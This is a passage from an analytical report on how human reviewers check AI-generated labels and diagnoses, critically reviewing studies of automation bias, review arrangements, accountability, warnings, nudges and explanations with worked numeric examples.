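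Answering first seemed to help when the AI was wrong and hurt slightly when it was right. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, the answer-first group was right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the other group. When the AI was right, the figures were 94 and 96 percent. Differences this small could be due to chance in a study of 19 people. Overall accuracy was 90 percent for the answer-first group, 91 percent for the other group and 94 percent for the AI alone.

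The answer-first radiologists rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of their 10,560 findings, which is about 5 percent of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. So the AI's assessment usually came too late to make a difference. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could easily have missed a real difference in time between the groups.

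One reason for the reluctance to revise may be that people feel sure of an answer they have just worked out. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers some evidence for this in an exploratory analysis of 206 trials in which 27 participants had given a different answer from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42 percent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. At that rate, if people with a confidence of 2 switched half the time, those with a confidence of 4 would switch about a quarter of the time. Sticking with a confident first answer is useful only if people are more confident when they are right.

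Helping people compare their own answer with the AI's might make them more willing to reconsider. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and an AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, not a significant difference. Those with only traditional resources scored 75 percent, and the AI alone scored 90 percent. The order seems to matter less when the system sets out the disagreement, but these averages do not show how clinicians fared when the AI was wrong.

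### The heart-sound trial

A more recent trial raises the possibility that answering first can make things worse. It was published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, and the figures here come from Neely's (2026) commentary on it, *A human in the loop is not a control*. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds and lowered its reliability in steps from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only six volunteered that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

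One group of physicians formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last block of cases, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

Neely gives no margin of error for this 13-point gap. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 24 physicians. If individual scores also had a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points, which is a guess, the gap would be borderline statistically significant. The gap also comes from a single, unusual block, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm, though better evidence that it does not reliably protect people from a failing system.

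The last block is also hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, so the physicians had worse evidence as well as a worse AI. The fall from 81 to 58 percent therefore cannot be attributed to the AI's reliability alone. Both groups presumably faced the same mismatch, so it does not make the comparison between them unfair, but it may have affected them differently. Physicians who answered first had to commit to an answer based on contradictory cues and may then have stuck to it. A wrong answer on the screen may have alerted the others that something was wrong.

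The answer-first group's initial answers could help decide between these explanations. If only 52 percent were right before the physicians saw the AI's answer, the AI probably did little further harm. If many more were right, the physicians gave up correct answers for wrong ones, and answering first did not work as intended.

The trial also used a system that was wrong every time, so it mainly tests whether people notice a breakdown. Most reviewers have to find occasional errors in a system that usually works, and the studies by Buçinca and colleagues and Fogliato and colleagues are more relevant to that task. They suggest that people who answer before seeing the model's answer follow fewer wrong answers but also ignore some right ones. Answering first is therefore best suited to reviewers who are at least as accurate as the model, or to a trial period in which an organization wants to see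 how the model affects its reviewers.

### Separate labels

The model and the reviewer can also label the same items independently. A simple comparison then finds the conflicts, and an adjudicator looks at both answers and decides. Unlike in the answer-first arrangement, the adjudicator can be someone who didn't label the item and so has no answer of their own to defend. This method requires a full human judgment on every item plus the adjudication, so it makes most sense for a sample, for reference answers, or for decisions where a mistake would have very serious consequences. It misses items on which the model and the reviewer make the same mistake, because the adjudicator sees only conflicts.

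Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, used this procedure to check a dataset of 600 invented office tasks. A language model had labeled each task with the permissions an AI agent would need for it, such as reading a database or sending external email. One reviewer labeled 60 of the tasks blind, making 688 yes/no decisions, and disagreed with the model on 20 of those decisions. The reviewer then reexamined the 20 disagreements alongside the model's justifications, and judged that the human label was wrong in 10 cases, the model's was wrong in 8, and 2 were ambiguous.

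If the human labels had been treated as correct, those 10 cases would have counted as model errors. But the same person wrote the blind labels and settled the conflicts, which Noyan acknowledges as a source of bias. The reviewer might defend an earlier answer or give way to a persuasive justification. Noyan published the reasons for each decision so that others can check them, but a second person would have been a better safeguard.

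The model had also rated the sensitivity of the data in each task as low, medium or high, and these ratings matched the reviewer's only 60 percent of the time. Of the 24 conflicts, the reviewer decided 17 in favor of the human label and 6 in favor of the model's, with 1 ambiguous. Noyan left these ratings out of the dataset's performance measures. Blind labels for 60 tasks were enough to show that the model's sensitivity ratings were much less dependable than its other set of labels.

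### Two model outputs

The last arrangement uses two models to label every item. The reviewer sees only the items where the models differ, with both outputs side by side. This saves a great deal of work, but it is reliable only if the models rarely make the same mistake, because nobody checks the items where they agree.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) applied the idea to French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. The models read each doctor's name, address and consultation hours from scanned pages. Each of the two pairs of models had its own human reviewer, and a final reviewer settled the differences between the two results. On a test page with 380 fields, the first two reviewers handled 70 and 100 conflicts, and the final reviewer corrected 16 fields. The final word error rate, roughly the share of words that were wrong, was 0.3 percent, compared with 4.4 to 14.1 percent for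 the individual models.

Each pair of models settled 74 to 82 percent of the fields without human help, but the three rounds of human work add up to 186 fields, about half the number on the page. On a larger set of 13,595 fields, the pairs agreed more than 85 percent of the time. But Yi had kept only 60 of 210 columns of text, removing long columns and those on which the models disagreed too much. Before this selection, the two pairs agreed on 80 and 75 percent of fields. A team that has to process every page should expect a workload closer to the one implied by those lower rates.

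Errors that nobody saw are harder to count. Yi multiplies the error rates of the first two models, 8.7 and 4.4 percent, and concludes that they should make the same mistake in fewer than 1 field in 250. This assumes that the models make errors independently, and it treats the share of wrong words as the share of wrong fields. The two models disagreed on 18.4 percent of the fields, and at least one of them was wrong each time, so their error rates per field must add up to at least 18.4 percent. The rates Yi used add up to only 13.1 percent. Yi also had a person check 60 fields on which the models agreed. The person found no errors, but a true error rate of almost 5 percent could still produce that result.

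When a source is misleading, models and people may all misread it in the same way, and the error can escape review. On the test page, the printed name "Taibout" was hyphenated across two lines. Both models in the first pair read it as "Taitbout," so their reviewer never saw it. The models in the second pair disagreed, but their reviewer also chose "Taitbout." The two results then matched, and the error got past the final reviewer too.

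Yi expects two conflicting outputs to reduce anchoring, because the reviewer has no single suggestion to accept. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for "Top-2" assistance, which involves more than one model answer, on 122 items where the AI had low confidence. With this help, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points over working alone on items the AI got right. On items it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper presents the uneven gain as a sign of overreliance. But advice usually helps more when it is right, and there is no sign here that people did worse with help than without it.

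Showing two outputs works best for tasks like transcription, where there are many ways to be wrong and two models are unlikely to make the same mistake. With yes/no labels, two models that are both wrong always agree.

### The running example under each arrangement

The table applies four of the arrangements to the 1,000 yes/no questions from the running example. It leaves out forced choice because no study has measured its effect. It requires further assumptions. The answer-first reviewer revises 5 percent of disagreements, as the veterinary radiologists did, and does so equally often whether the model is right or wrong. The adjudicator is a second person who, like the reviewer, is right 80 percent of the time. The second model also makes 100 errors, 50 of them on questions the first model also gets wrong.

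| Arrangement | Human judgments | Wrong answers caught (of 100) | Right answers spoiled (of 900) | Final answers right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 300 | 24 | 54 | 870 |
| Answer first | 1,260 | 76 | 171 | 805 |
| Separate labels | 1,260 | 64 | 36 | 928 |
| Two model outputs | 100 | 40 | 10 | 930 |

Answering first catches by far the most errors but gives the worst result. The reviewer disagrees with the model on 260 questions, and the model is right on 180 of them, so the reviewer has to settle more than 180 correctly to improve on the model's 900 right answers. A reviewer who almost never revises their answer settles only 85 correctly.

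Separate labeling does much better because a fresh judgment settles each conflict. Comparing the outputs of two models gives about the same result with less than a tenth of the human work, but 50 wrong answers never reach a person, compared with 20 under separate labeling. If 90 of each model's 100 errors were shared, the reviewer would see only 20 conflicts and the final result would be 906 correct labels.

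The ranking also depends on the reviewer's skill. If the reviewer were right 95 percent of the time when working alone, answering first would give about 947 right answers, and approving or rejecting would give 915. A team that does not know whether its reviewers are better or worse than the model can have them label a few hundred items blind, then compare their labels and the model's with reference answers before choosing an arrangement.

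## Deciding who answers for the label and what it costs to change it

The arrangements above determine who writes a label first and whose label stands by default. An organization also has to decide what to tell reviewers about where a label came from, how much work they must do to change it, and who answers for it if it is wrong. These choices can affect how many errors get through, even with the same model and reviewers.

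### A wrong grade from an AI or a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how a label's stated source affected the grades given by 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, already scored 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the fair score was easy to work out. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers and a fair score of 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw one with a single right answer and a fair score of 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told about half of each group that the score came from a colleague and the rest that it came from an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

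The table shows how far those grades were from the fair score. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off in either case.

| Score of 5 was | Average error, score from a colleague | Average error, score from an AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair score 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair score 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

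The paper's headline figure is a 22 percent larger error on harsh scores when teachers thought an AI had given them. This is based on a difference adjusted for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14 percent. Either way, the AI label accounted for less of the error than other factors did. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh score still ended up 1.4 points off on average, although they could see which answers were right. The experiment had no group that graded the same work without a suggested score, so it does not show how much of this error came from anchoring on the suggested 5.

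Goulas and colleagues write that teachers let harsh AI scores stand more often, but an average cannot show that. A difference of 0.30 in the average could mean that one teacher in ten left the 5 alone instead of raising it to 8, or that every teacher raised it slightly less.

For lenient scores, the source made no significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. A combined analysis gives better evidence that the direction of the error matters, because the AI label had a significantly different effect on harsh scores than on lenient ones. Whichever source the 5 was attributed to, teachers' average error was larger for lenient scores than for harsh ones, so the results don't show that they corrected lenient scores well.

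After grading, the teachers rated whoever had supplied the score on ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and how understandable the reasoning was. From these ratings, the researchers attribute about 73 percent of the AI label's effect on harsh scores to perceived ability and 47 percent to perceived responsibility. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two ratings overlap and the researchers analyzed each separately. They interpret the results to mean that teachers who saw the AI as competent and accountable for its decisions were more willing to leave its low mark in place. For lenient scores, the teachers rated the AI below a colleague on all five qualities, and these lower ratings were associated with stricter corrections.

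The explanation for why teachers corrected harsh scores less under the AI label is weak. Goulas and colleagues associate the AI label with higher perceived ability in one passage, but in another they report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both scenarios. If teachers thought the AI less able and deferred more to graders they thought able, they should have corrected harsh scores more under the AI label. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so those who had kept a low mark may have rated its source generously to justify their decision. The researchers call this analysis suggestive. The effect of the label is better supported, because they assigned the labels at random.

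They also recommend that AI grading tools signal competence and accountability so that teachers will examine the advice critically. This recommendation is strange because their analysis links teachers' perceptions of those same qualities to leaving harsh errors uncorrected.

On average, the teachers were neutral on whether AI can grade fairly (0.03 on a scale from −5 to +5) and slightly unwilling to let it grade (−1.03). Dolan (2026) reported the study under the headline *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. This is true of the teachers as a group, but it may not be true of many individual teachers. The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and they may not be the ones who objected to AI grading. The differences between these subgroups are also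 uncertain. A teacher can also oppose AI grading and still assume that there is a reason for a particular low mark.

### The same result from an AI or a urine test

A study of Danish primary care physicians found an effect in the opposite direction. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 physicians six written cases of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of an infection, received a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. For some, the result came from a dipstick, a urine test strip they use routinely. For the others, it was a prediction from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical records. Both had the same stated accuracy, with a positive result for 80 percent of infected patients and a negative result for 60 percent of uninfected ones.

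The physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result. After an AI result, the change was 7.6 points (41 percent) smaller. Much of this gap came from physicians who barely reacted to the AI. In the AI group, 34.1 percent of physicians changed their estimate by less than three points in most of their cases, compared with 6.7 percent in the dipstick group.

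With these accuracy figures, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. Someone who thinks an infection is 50 percent likely should raise that estimate to 67 percent after a positive result and lower it to 25 percent after a negative one. The physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI. They responded about the right amount to positive AI results but too little to negative ones, so they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

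The physicians could reasonably discount the AI somewhat, because equally accurate sources can add different amounts of information. The AI used the patient's records, and the physicians had already seen the patient's age, other illnesses and current prescriptions. A prediction that partly repeats known facts should change an estimate less than an independent test does.

But a later part of the experiment suggests that the physicians did not reason this way. They saw an AI result and a dipstick result together, and the researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. For these physicians, the dipstick result added little or no new information, yet they changed their estimates almost as much as those who believed the two results were independent. An organization that shows reviewers several signals should therefore not expect a note about the overlap to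 stop them counting the same evidence twice.

The teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague of unknown ability, while the physicians deferred less to an AI than to a test they knew from training and daily use. The physicians also gave their own estimate first and had no way to check the result they received, whereas the teachers could check the score against the list of answers. Any of these differences might explain the contrast, so a manager can't predict from either study whether an "AI-generated" tag will make reviewers more or less critical.

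Information about accuracy also affects reviewers in ways that are hard to predict. Huang and colleagues found that physicians reacted more strongly to positive AI results when the stated accuracy was higher. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI gave "over 21" or "under 21" recommendations and some participants received information about its accuracy. Those participants later rated its "over 21" recommendations as 5.8 percentage points more accurate than uninformed participants did, which was closer to the truth, but both groups had followed the AI to a similar extent. Reviewers who can give the right accuracy figure in a training quiz may therefore not be using it in their decisions.

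### What a correction costs

Approving a label often takes one click, while rejecting it may mean finding the right answer, typing it in and explaining the change. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra work affects what reviewers do. In the study, 2,784 crowdworkers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. They had to say whether it was the right figure for a given year and category of emissions. About half also had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to flag it.

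The researchers also varied whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth. The scores cover only the last seven tables, where four of the AI's figures were wrong and three were right.

In a study by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, participants who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. They judged 68 percent of the figures correctly, compared with 66 percent for participants who only flagged errors, and this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The abstract mentions the missed errors but not the drop in right figures rejected, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the requirement made the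 reviews worse overall, which the results do not show.

One unusual table could account for much of the drop in false rejections, because only three of the AI's figures in the scored set were right. The AI's figure for BlackBerry was one of them, but participants needed to know an accounting rule to see why, and only 21 percent accepted it. Participants who thought it was wrong but had no better figure to type may have let it stand.

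In the running example, extra work can improve or worsen the final labels, depending on the reviewer. Suppose the organization asks for a written reason with every rejection, and the reviewer therefore rejects a third fewer wrong answers and a third fewer right ones. The reviewer then catches 16 wrong answers instead of 24 and spoils 36 right ones instead of 54. The number of right final answers rises from 870 to 880, because most of this reviewer's rejections were mistakes. For a reviewer who is right 95 percent of the time when working alone, the total falls from 915 to 910. Both reviewers catch fewer errors, which may matter more than the total where a missed error could injure someone.

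Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that the extra work doesn't discourage corrections. Forced choice, described earlier, makes approving and rejecting take the same number of clicks, but a reviewer who disagrees still has to find the right answer. Splitting the work spares the person who flags from doing this. It would probably also produce more false alarms, so the second group must be free to decide that the model was right. If it has to replace every flagged label, it will turn false alarms into errors.

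Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures had a meaningful effect. This is a weak test of financial incentives, since the bonus was small and nine out of ten participants could not win it. The result for the first three figures is more surprising, because in the life-support simulation by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen the aid fail once were less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. A failure may have more effect when people find out about it, and the crowdworkers received no confirmation that a figure was wrong.

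The types of error that participants missed suggest that they lacked knowledge more than effort. They caught 82 percent of the figures with a typing mistake and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of those where seeing the error required understanding the reporting rules. Extra pay or easier corrections would not help someone who does not know the rule.

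About 1,200 of the participants had completed a survey of their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more negative attitudes accepted fewer wrong figures, rejected more right ones and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. But suspicious people had an advantage in this test because four of the seven figures were wrong. Someone who rejected everything would score 57 percent, and someone who accepted everything would score 43 percent. In a queue where the model is right nine times out of ten, the same suspicion could easily lower accuracy. In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' attitudes to AI also did not significantly affect how often they followed it. These results are not enough reason for a manager to choose reviewers for their dislike of AI.

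### Whether accountability makes people check

Making reviewers answer for the wrong labels they approve seems an obvious remedy when they otherwise face no consequences. Much of the relevant research comes from the group that ran the cockpit experiments. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites this study and earlier work by Tetlock, who found that accountability can reduce some biases and lead people to think in more complex ways. But Wilkins notes that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, so it may not apply to work with automated systems.

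The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in computerized cockpits. The researchers tried to make some pilots more accountable, but this did not significantly affect performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. An earlier paper by the same group, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), also links its results to whether participants felt accountable.

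The link between feeling accountable and checking does not prove that one causes the other, since conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots are also already responsible for passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may add little to the responsibility they feel. A student in a laboratory starts with almost none, and most reviewers of AI outputs are probably somewhere in between. Still, the pilot study is a reason to doubt that a sentence in a job description or a signature on a form will change how carefully people check.

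What reviewers have to answer for also matters. If a claims office tells its reviewers that they are responsible for accuracy but discusses only how many files they close per hour, they are in practice accountable for speed. Reviewers who must explain themselves only when they overrule the system are safest approving its output, while those questioned only about missed errors are safest rejecting anything doubtful, including many right answers.

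Even accountability that works as intended may not improve the labels. Suppose that the reviewer in the running example now examines all 1,000 answers, with the same accuracy as before. The catch rate rises from 24 to 80 percent, but the reviewer also changes 180 right answers to wrong ones, and the number of right final answers falls from 870 to 800. A reviewer who is right 95 percent of the time would raise that number from 915 to 950 by checking everything. More checking improves the total only if the reviewer's judgment is better than the model's, or if the reviewer can tell which answers to leave alone.

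### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the system and the organization behind it by letting the blame fall on the nearest human.

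The junior caseworker in the benefits office described at the beginning is in this position, because they have to defend refusals that only a senior colleague may reverse. Holding them responsible for a wrong refusal gives them reason to worry about a decision they cannot correct.

Lack of time has much the same effect. The crowdworkers in the emissions experiment spent an average of 48 seconds on each table after the first three. At that speed, 1,000 items would take more than 13 hours. An organization that allows one working day for them has in effect decided that many will get little or no examination. Requiring a reviewer to sign each one doesn't change that, and it makes the reviewer the person to blame for errors that the schedule made likely.

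Reviewers can also feel less responsible than they officially are. Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which deals mainly with military systems, warns that software may weaken its users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability. The teacher experiment suggests the same problem, since the paper reporting it associates leaving harsh marks in place with seeing the AI as responsible for them. A reviewer may then assume that the system answers for the label while the organization assumes that the reviewer does.

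Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, calls a decision an "unowned judgment" when an AI has shaped it and no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. In scientific peer review, one of Ye's examples, reviewers who use a language model to polish the wording of their own criticism still own that criticism. They can also adopt an objection that came from a model, provided that they have assessed it independently and can defend it. But if they submit a model's objection without being able to evaluate it, they do not own it, even though their names are on the report.

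A rule about whether someone used AI cannot separate these cases. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning banned language models from one reviewing track and allowed limited uses in another. It then used hidden prompts to find reviewers who had broken the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye points out that detecting a model's involvement does not show which parts of a review the reviewer delegated or whether they could defend them.

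Ye proposes that institutions identify the decisions for which a particular person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. In the benefits office, this could apply to every refusal but not to the routine categories that the model assigns to incoming mail. Ye argues for the proposal in a short position paper but does not test it. Its weak point is that people can endorse a decision as automatically as they approve a label. Institutions could ask reviewers to explain a few randomly chosen decisions without the model's justification in front of them, which would be harder to do automatically than ticking a box that says "I take responsibility."

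The requirement to take responsibility for correction is useful because it covers more than blame. Someone has to reopen the case, inform the person affected and find out whether the same error occurred elsewhere. A reviewer can often do the first two but rarely the third, which requires access to the model and to other reviewers' decisions. Legal duties aside, it makes sense to hold reviewers responsible for errors they had the time, evidence, knowledge and authority to correct. The manager who set the quota or chose the model should answer for the rest, since only the manager can prevent them from recurring.

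For this to work, reviewers must be able to admit that they did not check something. Ye describes a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists hid their use of AI from colleagues because it might look like laziness or poor editorial standards. Their organizations then could not agree on which uses were acceptable. Similarly, if marking a label "not examined" counts against reviewers, those who run out of time will probably approve it instead, and the log will show a completed review.

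## Choosing warnings, explanations and checks for reviewers

After deciding who writes a label first and who is responsible for it, an organization can still change what reviewers see next to the model's answer. It can warn them that the model makes mistakes, flag doubtful answers or show the model's reasons. It can also send them only the answers most likely to be wrong. Any of these measures may affect how reviewers judge right answers as well as wrong ones, so the most useful measures help reviewers tell the two apart.

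### Warnings

The simplest measure is a notice that the model can be wrong, which should give reviewers a reason to look at the item before accepting the answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such notices in three experiments with 616 students and online participants. Participants classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, based on whether most cells were dark or light. For the first 60 samples, a simulated AI suggested an answer. Ten of its suggestions were wrong, all on samples with the same 60-to-40 split between the colors. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

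In the first experiment, the notice gave either the AI's error rate or its accuracy. In the other two, it said that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
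| 1: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing the error rate is better than emphasizing the accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. Participants who read "20% wrong" differed significantly only from those who read neither figure, and only in the second half of the AI phase.

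The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment and almost none in the third while the AI was on. Since the warning and the task were the same, it makes sense to combine the two results, weighted by the number of participants. In the combined results, people followed the wrong suggestion 24 percent of the time with the warning and 32 percent without it. With yes/no labels, that means people caught 76 percent of wrong suggestions instead of 68 percent.

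The effect may have been modest partly because most people had already noticed the AI's mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80 percent of participants in both AI groups said they had detected errors, and those participants estimated the error rate at about 20 percent, close to the true rate of 17 percent. They knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but still followed it on the samples it got wrong. A notice describing the kind of sample the AI failed on might have helped more, but none of the experiments tested one.

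The warnings did not seem to make people reject correct suggestions. In the second experiment, error rates on the hardest samples that the AI got right were about 6 percent with and without the warning. This is weak evidence that the same would hold for other tasks, because these participants could do the job well without the AI. In the third experiment, people without the AI made about two errors on the first 60 samples, while those with it made about four.

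In the running example, making the reviewer more suspicious would reduce the number of right final answers. If a warning led the reviewer to accept 60 percent of answers unchecked instead of 70 percent, they would catch 32 wrong answers instead of 24, but they would also make 72 right answers wrong instead of 54. The number of right final answers would fall from 870 to 860.

### Errors that outlast the AI

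The last column of the table shows that people can learn to repeat a model's mistakes. In the third experiment, participants who had used the AI without a warning later misclassified 24 percent of samples of the kind it had got wrong, compared with 6 percent for people who had never used it. Those who had used it also tended to classify evenly mixed samples, which have no right answer, in the direction of the AI's error.

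The evidence that a warning prevents this is mixed. After the AI was turned off, the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used it, while the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning offered some protection. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the third experiment alone does not establish a benefit. The larger gap in the second experiment makes some benefit more likely.

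The second phase came right after the first, so these results do not show how long the habit lasts. The habit could still distort evaluations that use blind labels, because a reviewer who has worked with the model for months may repeat its errors without seeing its answer. The model would then look more accurate than it is. This is another reason to get reference answers from people who have not seen any of the model's output.

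### Nudges

A *nudge* steers people by changing how a choice appears, without removing any options. Unlike a general warning, it can draw attention to particular answers.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. As in Qazi's 2025 trial, the physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, here version 5.1. This time, both groups received recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a confidence score and traffic light for each case.

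The score was an average from three language models of different families. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the light was red if this average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy and green only if it reached 100 percent. Anything in between was orange, to keep physicians alert, and even a green light came with a caution.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, but the figure is an average over all six cases and does not show how the nudge affected scores on the three sound ones. If it made no difference on those, it raised scores on the flawed cases by about 15 points. If it lowered scores on the sound cases by 5 points, the gain on the flawed ones was about 20. The difference would matter a great deal to a hospital where nine recommendations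 out of ten are right, because any loss on sound cases would affect most of its decisions.

As in the earlier trial, the score includes points for evidence and next steps as well as for the diagnosis, so it also can't be converted into a catch rate.

The traffic light also gave physicians new information, in effect a second opinion from three other models, so it's debatable whether the improvement came from a nudge in the usual sense. Showing the accuracy figure alone might have done little, but the trial combined the two cues, so their separate effects are unknown.

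The planted errors may have made the light look more useful than it would be in practice. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same mistakes. On a misleading case, several models can make the same mistake, as two did with the hyphenated name in the French directories, and the light could then be green for a wrong answer. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the light might check that answer less carefully than if there had been no light.

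### Explanations

An explanation lets a reviewer consider the model's reasons as well as its answer. It may reveal a mistake or make a wrong answer more convincing.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to type in a diagnosis for each of 20 cases, based on a short description and at least one scan. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its errors left in, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification.

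| Format | Cases the model got right | Radiologists kept a wrong diagnosis | Radiologists departed from a right diagnosis | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 15 of 20 | 25–31% | 10–19% | +5.0 points |
| List of five | 13 of 20 (first choice) | 63–80% | 12–25% | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 30% | 6–9% | +12.2 points |

The ranges span the separate figures Spitzer and colleagues reported for sound and faulty explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

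They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. That may be true compared with the list, but not compared with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists who saw the reasoning kept wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped in two other ways. Radiologists accepted more of the right diagnoses, and the model got one more case right when it produced its reasoning.

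Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when a statistical analysis accounted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage in cases where the model's output was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists were right 94 percent of the time with the reasoning, 96 percent with the list and 90 percent with the diagnosis alone. The total gain is therefore real for this group of radiologists, but it is poor evidence that reasoning helps reviewers catch more of the model's errors.

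The result for the list is more worrying, because a list resembles physicians' routine practice of considering several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases where the first choice was wrong. The order may have encouraged radiologists to take the top answer. The size of the difference between formats is uncertain, because each format produced errors on only four to seven cases, and the cases differed between formats.

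The radiologists found the formats about equally helpful, so a manager who chooses an explanation format by asking reviewers which one they like may miss a large difference in how they use each one.

Other evidence gives little reason to expect explanations to solve the problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians were right 61.7 percent of the time when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI. With explanations added, the figure was 63.9 percent, which was not a significant improvement. Vicente and Matute also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that explanations had no significant effect on the performance of people working with AI.

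An average effect of zero could result from two opposite effects that cancel out. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for such effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), an online experiment with 200 participants. All of them classified prices with help from an AI, and some also saw how individual features had contributed to each of its predictions. The researchers counted how often people gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, the "negative consultations" described at the beginning.

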